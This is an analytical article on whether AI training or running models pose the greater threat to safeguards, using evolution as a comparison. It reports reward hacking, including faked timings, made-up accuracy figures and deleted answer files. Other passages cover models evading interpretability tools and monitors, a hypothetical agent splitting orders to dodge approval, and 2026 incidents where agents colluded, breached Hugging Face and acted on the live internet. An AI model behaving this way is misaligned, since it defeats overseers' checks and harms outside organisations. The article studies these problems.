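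Supervision makes training less dangerous than an equally powerful unsupervised search if the developer notices what is going wrong. A flaw in a grader can be harder to notice than a farmer's dead hens, because it may show up in only a few transcripts out of millions. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes a safety check, that check becomes part of the training signal, and passing it is no longer independent evidence of safety. Unlike a dog, which knows nothing of its breeder's plans, a language model may also have read how developers test models like it.

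### A smaller search with a single target

The largest published estimates of the computation used to train one model are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives about that figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Companies rarely publish such figures themselves, so there may have been larger runs. Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10⁴¹ operations, 200 trillion times as many.

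Evolution has also run far more trials than gradient descent. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 scored attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. HIV infects that many cells in a single patient in less than an hour and a half. A model learns more from each step in the earlier stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But even if every step of Llama's training had been worth one blind trial for each of its weights, the total would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ trials, compared with the roughly 10³¹ lives that Cotra's figures imply for evolution.

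Training is therefore a much smaller search than evolution but a better directed one, since the grader scored every attempt in R1-Zero's training. The smaller number of attempts offers little protection if the grader has a flaw close to the model's ordinary behaviour, because a few million are enough to find it.

The low total matters more when several unlikely changes have to coincide. If a breach takes three steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and partial success is not rewarded, 5.3 million random attempts have about a 0.5% chance of producing a breach. However, a reasoning model's attempts are not random.

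### When the source of variation can reason

Many graders give gradient descent no slope to follow. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to the result. Reinforcement learning gets around this by changing how likely the model is to repeat what it did. In the simplest version, for a single attempt,

change in w = η × (score − average score) × ∂ log P / ∂w,

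where P is the probability that the model gave to that attempt. If the attempt scored above average, the training program makes it more likely, and if it scored below average, less likely. If every attempt at a question scores the same, nothing changes. Gradient descent still computes how to alter each weight, but it can only strengthen or weaken what the model has tried, much as natural selection can only act on mutations that have occurred.

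Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas gradient descent can work on attempts produced with foresight. A reasoning model can read the problem, predict that one approach will fail, and switch to another before it gives an answer. It may find all three steps within a few attempts. The training program, which is as blind as natural selection, will then strengthen whatever led to the success.

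Some systems combine reasoning with selection without changing any weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs. It prompts a language model to modify some of the better ones, then runs and scores the new versions and adds promising ones to the collection. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, used 49.

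FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, relied on a weaker model and used millions of suggestions per problem. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. In the team's tests, AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small language model, and also when the model always started from the same initial program instead of building on earlier successes. The quality of the suggestions and the accumulated trials both contributed. This fits the history of human invention, in which foresight mostly reduced the number of trials without replacing them.

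This change in the source of variation weakens the fifth premise more than the other differences do. The premise treats training as the blind stage and run time as the stage with foresight. But in reinforcement learning, each attempt is a run of the model, so any foresight the model has is already at work during training. Evolution has no real parallel, because mutations don't come from anything with foresight.

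Reasoning can make the combined search more or less dangerous. A model that concentrates on the task may come across fewer flaws in the grader than random variation would, but if it reasons about how the grader works, it can find flaws that 5 million random attempts would probably miss.

Those who reject the comparison between evolution and AI training often find it reassuring that the comparison fails. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that humanity's rapid rise had specific causes that AI training lacks, so evolution should not even serve as an illustration of what AI will do. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the two processes differ greatly, but they think the differences make matters worse. They argue that human kindness depended on our ancestors' circumstances, including their small genomes and their need for one another. If evolution started again from jellyfish,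 it would almost certainly not produce the same values. Gradient descent is a different kind of search applied to different problems, so it is even less likely to produce them.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects AI models to become kind because humans did, but a weaker one to someone who expects it because developers reward kindness directly and check the results, since natural selection did neither. It also doesn't show whether the training search or the running model is the greater threat to safeguards. A model with bad values may lack the skill or opportunity to get past a safeguard, and training can exploit a faulty grader without giving the model bad values.

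## The training process as a threat to safeguards

Training can defeat a safeguard even if the model isn't scheming. This only requires that the safeguard makes mistakes and that its verdicts influence how the model's weights change. A safeguard whose verdicts influence the weights is part of the training signal. The grader in reinforcement learning is always part of that signal. A monitor, a safety check or a tool that examines the model's inner workings may be too, depending on how the developer uses its results.

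### How training reinforces a grader's mistakes

Suppose a model is learning to repair faulty programs, and a grader passes or fails each attempt. The attempts vary because the model generates its words partly at random. The grader wrongly passes a few of them, perhaps because its tests leave out a certain case. The training program uses only the scores, so it strengthens whatever led to those passes as well as whatever led to the deserved ones. In the next round the model makes more attempts of the same kind, the grader passes those too, and the next update makes such attempts more likely still.

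A fairly accurate grader can still do a lot of harm on difficult tasks. Let h be the share of attempts that really succeed and e the chance that the grader passes a failure. Then

share of passes that are undeserved = (1 − h)e / (h + (1 − h)e).

If 1% of failed attempts pass by mistake, only about 1% of all passes are undeserved when half of attempts succeed. When just 1% of attempts succeed, about half of the passes are undeserved, and training reinforces failed attempts almost as often as successful ones.

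An exploit can also spread quickly once training has found it. Suppose that each round makes every approach more common in proportion to its average score, which is also how a gene spreads through a population. If honest work passes 20% of the time and an exploit tried once in a thousand attempts always passes, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows fivefold each round. Exploits make up 38% of attempts after four rounds and 76% after five. Real training takes much smaller steps, so the exploit would take longer to spread.

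OpenAI ran into a harmless version of this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a grader to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with the grader mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to train new ones. Nobody intended this result, and as far as anyone can tell, the models didn't either.

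The same thing can happen without the model planning at all. In a 2018 study that Rogero cites, Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital took each X-ray. Recognising the hospital lowered the training error because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, but the networks did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

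### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests

The best-known case of a blind search defeating a check comes from digital evolution, in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field, including one from Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University.

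Ofria's organisms could perform small tasks that let them run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how they coped with high mutation rates, and improvements in copying speed would have confused the results. So he made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

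Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to reproduce, and the system let them through.

He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of not doing it during the test, and if it passed, it copied itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

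None of these programs could have known about the test in any ordinary sense. Ofria's test decided which mutants survived, so it favoured any mutation that made an organism look slow in the test and run fast elsewhere. His last version worked because it measured the behaviour he cared about under normal conditions, which left no separate test conditions to exploit. That version was still part of the selection process, so a safeguard can be part of the process and still work if it measures the right thing.

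Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution. In one experiment, the candidate programs had to produce output that matched files of correct answers. After several generations, one candidate deleted the answer files. The grader gave full marks to every candidate when it found nothing to compare, so many perfect scores appeared at once. In another experiment, the grader limited how much processor time a program could use, so GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

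The editors chose the collection's 32 such stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that blind search can find these flaws, but not how often it does. Most of the flaws were also easy to find, because exploiting them took only simple behavior, such as deleting a file or doing nothing. The researchers usually fixed a flaw once they noticed it.

### Reward hacking in current models

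*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that recent models cheated on METR's tasks. It mostly covers o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. The higher rate on RE-Bench may be partly because the model could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder.

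In one example, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to take almost no time to run.

The model apparently understood what people wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time. Instructions made little difference to its behavior. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 of 20 with an instruction not to cheat, and 19 of 20 with an instruction to use only methods the designer probably intended. With only 20 runs of each, these differences may be due to chance.

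METR's tests don't train the models, so METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned it high scores, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. METR did not observe the training. The model may also have treated some of the tasks as games in which unusual solutions were welcome.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested 13 models from four companies on tasks such as searching logs and training a small prediction model. Every task had an honest solution, but models could also find shortcuts, as in many real test environments. One task was to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never loaded the prediction model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

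The 13 models' rates of cheating ranged from 0% to 13.9%. R1-Zero had the highest rate, while DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from that base, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on example answers. The reported margins of error imply about 275 scored runs per model, so V3 cheated in only one or two, but a gap this size is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because all of the later training differed between the two models. Thaman also found that, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models whose training relied more on reinforcement learning cheated more, though those models also differ in other ways.

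In Thaman's tests, protecting the grading files, limiting which files the model could read and checking each step cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about as many tasks as before. But when Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts as they were, the rate rose for all 13 models. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones, although increases that small could be chance for any one model. The tests measured finished models, so they do not show what happened in training, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation that shortcuts matter most where honest success is rare.

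The problem persists in later models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

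Cheating also happens outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 transcripts of coding models at work, many from a public dataset. According to Rogero, nearly 2% of the public transcripts contained misbehaviour that was flagrant or had serious consequences. This misbehaviour included false claims of success and attempts to weaken the checks on the model's work.

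These figures can't be combined into one rate, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns, because the studies count different things and give models different opportunities to cheat. For example, Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a maker of programming software, judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known answer for 63% of its successful solutions to one set of problems, whereas METR's 0.7% is a share of all runs. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

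There is some evidence that training itself strengthens the habit. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They used further training to give o3 beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grader would reward, then tested what it did when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference was stronger the further its training had gone.

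A faulty grader may also worsen a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks it grades. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Rogero, these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complicated tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that it was following instructions when it cheated, worked better. Nobody understands very well why this works, and later research has found gaps in it.

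METR warns that another remedy, penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating during training, can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them. Thaman did something similar, with good results.

### Whether training is an adversary

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI developers should think like computer security experts, who assume that any flaw in a system will eventually matter because someone is looking for it. Quintin Pope, who wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disagrees. One of his critics wrote that the core difference between computer security and ordinary software engineering is whether the system is "thinking back". Pope answers that the laws governing training are not thinking back, so they are not adversaries. He accepts that a misaligned model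 would think back once it existed, but his claim is about training itself.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* quotes Yudkowsky's view that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". A process that selects for unusual results will reach states that the designer never imagined, whether or not anyone intends it. The essay gives the example of Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects solely by how few of their members reached adulthood. Some groups laid fewer eggs, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly or ate more of the eggs and larvae.

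The essay's own version of the argument starts from the assumptions a developer relies on, such as that a model trained to predict text will not learn to make long-term plans. Optimisation cannot break a true assumption, but if the assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to discover the behaviour the developer had ruled out. The developer would then be safer with a worse learner, which is why the essay calls the situation adversarial.

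One commenter replied that false assumptions are dangerous in any machine. A nuclear reactor built on a mistaken calculation can melt down without learning anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption was false and do nothing about it. The essay's author answered that the relevant assumptions here are about the learning system itself. That is true of graders, because training shifts the model's attempts towards a grader's mistakes and makes them more common, which doesn't happen with a mistake in a reactor's design. A developer who measures a grader's error rate as 1% on ordinary attempts before training can't expect it to stay at 1%.

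Despite their argument about adversaries, Pope and his critics both accept that training strengthens whatever it rewards. They disagree about how hard it is to reward the right things. Pope points out that people come to crave ice cream only after eating it and finding it rewarding, and concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI model for bad actions. One critic complained that this amounts to telling developers to use the true reward function, which they don't have, though Pope had said that it would not be easy. The evidence from METR and Thaman favours the critics on how hard it is. Companies have a commercial reason to stop rewarding cheating, because it annoys customers, yet models from several companies still cheat.

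### Tools that read a model's inner workings

The difference between training and a running model is especially clear in interpretability, the study of how a network's internal numbers produce its behaviour. Researchers hope to build tools that detect deception by inspecting those numbers, even in a model whose words and actions show no sign of it. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, preferred using such a tool to check a finished model rather than making it part of training.

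Nanda reasons that a model gets no feedback on how its own thoughts are represented. It may learn which statements people believe, because people react to them, but it gets no such feedback on which pattern of internal numbers stands for "I am lying". So it might be able to deceive every person it talks to without knowing how to deceive a tool that reads those numbers. He compares this to having his mind read by advanced aliens. Even if he knew they were doing it, he wouldn't know how to hide a deceptive thought from their instruments.

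Training is different because it changes the representation directly. Suppose a developer adds the tool's alarm to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the task + λ × strength of the alarm,

where λ sets how much the alarm counts. If the tool is itself a calculation that backpropagation can run through, gradient descent computes how each weight affects the alarm, which is exactly the information the running model lacks. There are then two ways to reduce the alarm. The model can stop being deceptive, or its internal numbers can change so that the tool no longer recognises the deception. Both lower the total error, and the slope at the present weights decides which happens. Nanda therefore doubted that a tool could survive this pressure without breaking.

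This is the best argument in this debate for seeing training as the greater threat, because foresight gives the model little help while a blind process has all the information it needs. But the argument rests on intuition, and Nanda presented it that way. When he put the question to a small discussion group, others held the opposite view on both points.

They doubted that a running model would be so helpless. A model that expected a scan might learn to avoid deceptive thoughts at key moments by preparing habits that led to the action it wanted, much as a person rehearses a false story until it comes automatically. The model would not need to know how the tool worked.

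They were also more hopeful about using tools in training. A skilled deceiver might be able to fool the tool, but training would have to produce a clumsy one first, and the tool would catch it. If the tool penalised the clumsy deceiver, it would steer training away before a skilled one emerged. The penalty would create a fitness valley, like the very high dose right next to the drug-free region on Baym's plate.

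Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, makes a similar case in more detail. He thinks a developer who has to decide whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost, since a capable deceiver may be able to fool any available tool. He argues that developers should instead use tools throughout training to keep it from producing a deceptive model. The tools would then need to work only on the models that training passes through. They could also look for something simpler than deception that has to come first, such as a model developing goals beyond its immediate task.

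Hubinger's proposal works only if training has no easy way around the valley. If the tool misses some mild form of deception that also improves the score, training can get past the valley in small steps, as the bacteria did once there was a moderate dose in between. His proposal also requires developers to inspect models throughout a training run. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that they have little reason to, because their teams are short of time and mostly look for faults that customers would notice, which a well-hidden schemer might not cause.

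The developer's response to an alarm affects how strongly training favors models that evade the tool. Adding the alarm to the training error creates this pressure at every update, while stopping the run to look for the cause creates it only occasionally. A developer can do both, and one participant in the discussion under Nanda's post said that it was "not an either-or". The developer could train against one tool and keep a different one back to check the result, though this helps only if the two don't miss the same problems.

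### What training cannot press on

If a safeguard's results never affect an update, training has no way to favour behaviour that gets past it. If Ofria had only recorded his test results and deleted nothing, his organisms would have faced no selection pressure to evolve a special response to the test. This is the main limit on the case against training, and it gives developers a reason to keep some safeguards out of the training signal. OpenAI does this with its models' written reasoning. METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see partly because OpenAI had not trained against that reasoning, and found it reassuring that the company could detect the misbehaviour.

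It is hard to keep a safeguard outside the training process. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that a technical error let the grader see Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected two other models, one of which had already had a smaller leak. A developer can test for such leaks by changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and checking whether the scores change. Reading 100 random grader inputs would also almost certainly have exposed the larger leak, since the chance of seeing no affected input would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the smaller leak affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have missed it at least 99% of the time.

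People disagree about whether the larger leak had any effect. It was confined to office work, using a computer's graphical interface, and some science and engineering tasks. One commenter argued that the grader in such tasks only checks whether the model did the job, so the reasoning would not have changed the score. Another thought that a grader that could read a stated intention to cheat would probably have marked it down. An appendix to the post suggests a bigger problem than these accidents. A model may not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers could change how it reasons even if the grader never sees the reasoning.

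A developer can also bring a safeguard partly inside the training process by choosing between models. Suppose a company trains eight versions and releases the one that scores best on a safety check. By Yudkowsky's measure, that is at most log₂ 8, or three, bits of optimisation towards passing the check. This is far less pressure than R1-Zero was under from 5.3 million graded attempts, but it adds up if the company repeats this with every new model.

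For the same reason, a test that finds little misbehaviour becomes harder to interpret over time. METR said that if future models showed much less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, it might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't tell whether it misbehaves less or has learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore asks developers to help determine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

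Training puts direct pressure only on safeguards that affect its updates, but it can weaken other safeguards indirectly. In Anthropic's study, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became more likely to interfere with monitors. A flaw in one grader can therefore produce a model inclined to work against a safeguard that never affected an update. Whether it succeeds depends on what it can work out about that safeguard while the model is running.

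## The running model as a threat to safeguards

The second half of the fifth premise is that the running model is like a human designer. This is true if the model can replace trials with predictions, as Fermi did with his reactor, and can do so against safeguards as well as on its tasks.

### What planning adds to search

Suppose a company lets a model order office furniture. Yesterday the company added a rule that a manager must approve any purchase over $500, and today an employee asks the model for $900 worth of chairs. The model could ask the manager for approval, or it could place two orders of $450, which no manager would see.

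Training cannot have prepared the model for this particular rule, because the rule did not exist yet. But to get round it, the model only needs to understand how spending limits work, and its training text contains many examples of people getting round them.

A plan can also include steps that gain nothing by themselves. The model may first have to ask the supplier for two separate quotes, which takes time and doesn't itself get any chairs delivered. A search that keeps only immediate improvements would drop that step. Reinforcement learning can reward the whole sequence, but only after some attempt has included every step.

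A planner may also succeed on its first attempt, which matters because each failure risks detection. If a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting any one attempt, a search that fails 999 times before it succeeds has a chance of 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 23,000, of getting that far undetected. A planner that succeeds on its first attempt has a 99% chance of going undetected.

The advantage of foresight shrinks as plans get longer. If a model has an 80% chance of being right about each step, a ten-step plan has only an 11% chance of working the first time. The model can check its progress and correct mistakes, but every check is another action that a monitor might notice.

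### Reasoning around a trained rule

Safety training changes the model itself, so in principle it protects against a running model even where nobody is monitoring it. One argument against relying on it is that a model can use general reasoning to get around a trained rule without breaking it in any form that training covered.

In one hypothetical case, an AI system plans experiments for a laboratory staffed by people. Training has taught it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving them. Long sets of instructions cause delays because the staff review them. The system notices the delays. It can't think about avoiding review, but it can treat the delays as a scheduling problem. It redraws the laboratory as a diagram of points and connections, as it might for a strategy game, and searches for the quickest route through. That route is to send the long instructions on a certain weekday,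 after a dozen short ones. The system has found a time when the staff check less carefully, without thinking about deceiving anyone.

Every technique in this story is useful for honest work. Developers could train the system to avoid thoughts about reviewers, but they can't train it to stop restating problems in other terms without making it worse at almost everything. Avoiding review would get the experiments done sooner, and a system that is good at discovering useful facts has many ways to discover that one. Gradual training may give no warning, because the techniques can improve a little at a time on harmless problems and then work against a safeguard the first time the system applies them to one.

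The story is invented, and the argument doesn't depend on real models thinking this way. It does assume that safety training produces something like a reflex, triggered by certain kinds of thought. A model that had come to want the staff to understand its work would have a reason to tell them about the delays, however it described the problem to itself. Developers can't easily tell whether they have produced the reflex or the desire, because a model with either one behaves well in situations that resemble its training. They can sometimes avoid the question by arranging the work so that the model gains nothing by evading review.

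### Contraception as a precedent

People who expect reasoning to get around training often cite contraception, because it shows reasoning separating the sex drive from reproduction. The people who developed the contraceptive pill used the same abilities as the model in the chairs example. None of their ancestors had encountered such a pill, and many of the steps in developing it, such as working out the structure of hormones, did nothing to satisfy the sex drive.

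Selection can respond to the pill, but slowly. Suppose a new mutation made its carriers want more children, and they had 10% more than everyone else. The mutation would take about 456 generations, or 11,400 years, to spread through 8 billion people, by the formula 2 ln(N)/s. Selection on existing genetic differences would act sooner, but still over generations, whereas the pill came into wide use within about a decade.

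Some critics doubt that people have abandoned what evolution selected for. They argue that selection never had a single aim but favoured many traits, including the desire for sex, the desire for children and the urge to look after them, and that most people still have all three. Parents also limited their families through neglect and infanticide long before modern contraception, and foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can use their children's labour. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued in 2023 that the human brain has been a great success even in evolutionary terms, since the population has grown from a few million before farming to over 8 billion now.

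These replies weaken the claim that human values have completely diverged from reproduction. They are less effective against the narrower claim that people can use reasoning to separate the two when they want to, as couples who use contraception clearly do.

Another reply is that evolution gave little guidance. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist points out that selection depended only on which genes spread, not on how, and that many different drives would have met that standard. The optimist adds that developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which leaves far less room for surprises. The pessimist answers that a model trained this way has learned to seem good to the people judging it, much as early humans would have seemed devoted to reproduction.

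More important for safeguards, humans never evolved a mechanism to detect or prevent contraception, so the inventors of the condom had no defence to defeat. The precedent shows that a planner can pursue a drive without the result that the drive once produced, but not whether it can also get past a barrier that someone has put in its way.

Pain is a closer precedent. It is a safeguard on behaviour that stops an animal from using an injured limb. People block it with drugs, sometimes for good reasons, such as surgery, and sometimes to finish a match on a damaged knee. But pain evolved in animals that could not make painkillers, whereas developers know that their models can reason, so they can design safeguards with that in mind.

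### Random testing and reasoning models on the same code

Computer security offers a more direct test, because people have used both blind search and reasoning models to look for flaws in the same programs. In fuzzing, the blind method, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Modern fuzzers such as AFL also keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and make further random changes to it, so they combine blind variation with selection.

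*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic used the model to search well-known software for flaws. The model first rated each file of a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. The team then set separate copies of the model to work on different files, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Two of the flaws the model found had been in the software for a very long time.

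| | FFmpeg (video software) | OpenBSD (operating system) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the flaw | 16 years | 27 years |
| Earlier automated testing | faulty line run five million times | no figure published |
| Model runs on the whole program | several hundred | about 1,000 |
| Cost of those runs | about $10,000 | under $20,000 |
| Other findings | several important flaws | several dozen |

The five million figure comes from *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme that lets other organisations use the model for defence. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted. A single test video can run the same line many times, so the number of different videos may have been much lower.

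The fuzzers had evidently reached the right place in FFmpeg, but the line fails only for a video built very differently from any ordinary video. A fuzzer favors inputs that reach lines it hasn't run before, but it usually gives little or no preference to inputs that come closer to making a line fail. Suppose a line fails for just one value of a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. Five million random tries would have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting that value. A model that reads the code can identify the condition and build an input that meets it.

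The OpenBSD case looks even more like a fitness valley. The system crashed only when two bugs combined, one normally harmless and the other normally impossible to reach. A fuzzer that triggered the first bug alone would have had no failure to detect.

The same pattern appeared on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing service, already covers. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, caused fewer than half as many mild crashes and took control of none.

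This is good evidence that reasoning finds flaws that large amounts of blind search miss, but the comparison is unequal. The model searched after the fuzzers, so it could find only flaws they had missed. If the model had gone first, the fuzzers might have found flaws that it missed. Human reviewers also have foresight, yet they had missed these flaws for years, so foresight alone doesn't explain the model's success. Part of what changed is that a company can now buy hundreds of careful readings of a program instead of a few.

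The model's success also depended on the number of runs. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it.

Fuzzing is probably still the cheaper way to find any flaw that random inputs trigger often enough. Carlini and colleagues give no cost for fuzzing, so this comparison is rough. If the OpenBSD runs produced 40 findings, each cost about $500. At five cents an hour, $500 rents one processor core for 10,000 hours, and at 500 tests a second that core could run 18 billion tests. A flaw that one random input in a billion triggers would therefore be cheaper to find by fuzzing. Google credits its OSS-Fuzz project with finding tens of thousands of bugs, and Carlini and colleagues still call fuzzers a critical part of software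 security.

These results apply most directly to access limits, because the barriers around a test machine are also software. They are weaker evidence about a grader or monitor whose code the model can't read. They also suggest that a new model can make an existing safeguard inadequate. Given known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for this, and attributes the improvement to better coding, reasoning and ability to work alone.

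### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Three sets of incidents came to light in the summer of 2026, all from tests of how well models could attack computer systems. The incidents involved agents, models that work through long tasks on their own with tools such as a command line.

In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and based on six days at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its systems. According to *OpenAI, independent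 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week later.

The agents made plans, and some took steps that made sense only as part of a larger plan. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

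Much of this effort was based on a mistake. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They then spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained those answers honestly, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never put that check in place, so the agents could have submitted the answers without disguising them.

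This case fits Gwern's point about biased planners. A blind search that tried submitting the answers would have scored highly at once, without needing to attack anyone. The agents' foresight made them worse at defeating the actual scorer and also led them into another company's systems. A planner that is wrong about how a safeguard works may therefore do more damage because of that error.

The evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had trained the models. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary with the same title, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and that the agents under investigation rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

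### The British tests and Anthropic's four incidents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a volunteer software maintainer rejected what the agent had sent. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that it had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

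The models differed widely in how often they acted out of bounds. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models never did so in 44 combined runs, although with so few runs their true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are mostly not independent of one another.

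In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents involved seven runs of four models, again during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. These figures don't give a useful incident rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to do anything similar.

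The three sets of incidents tested different safeguards. OpenAI's agents got past limits on their access. AISI had opened its test machines to the internet on purpose, and Anthropic's were connected by mistake, so in those cases the models did not have to bypass any barrier to get online. The safeguard that failed there was mainly the models' own training, which should have kept them from attacking real targets. AISI had never told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

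### How much of this was foresight

The tendency to pursue a high score by any means may well have come from training. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind its research model and found that cheating and probing systems outside the task had both become more common as the runs went on. Training had rewarded both. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during one of those runs, so the idea of contacting each other predated July. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to work together.

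The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence that run-time foresight is a threat separate from training. The agents seem to have acquired their aim and some of their habits in training. They then reasoned their way to the particular plan, including a theory of how the scorer worked, which they had drawn from a paper. Fixing the training signal might have prevented the attack, and so might containing the agents better.

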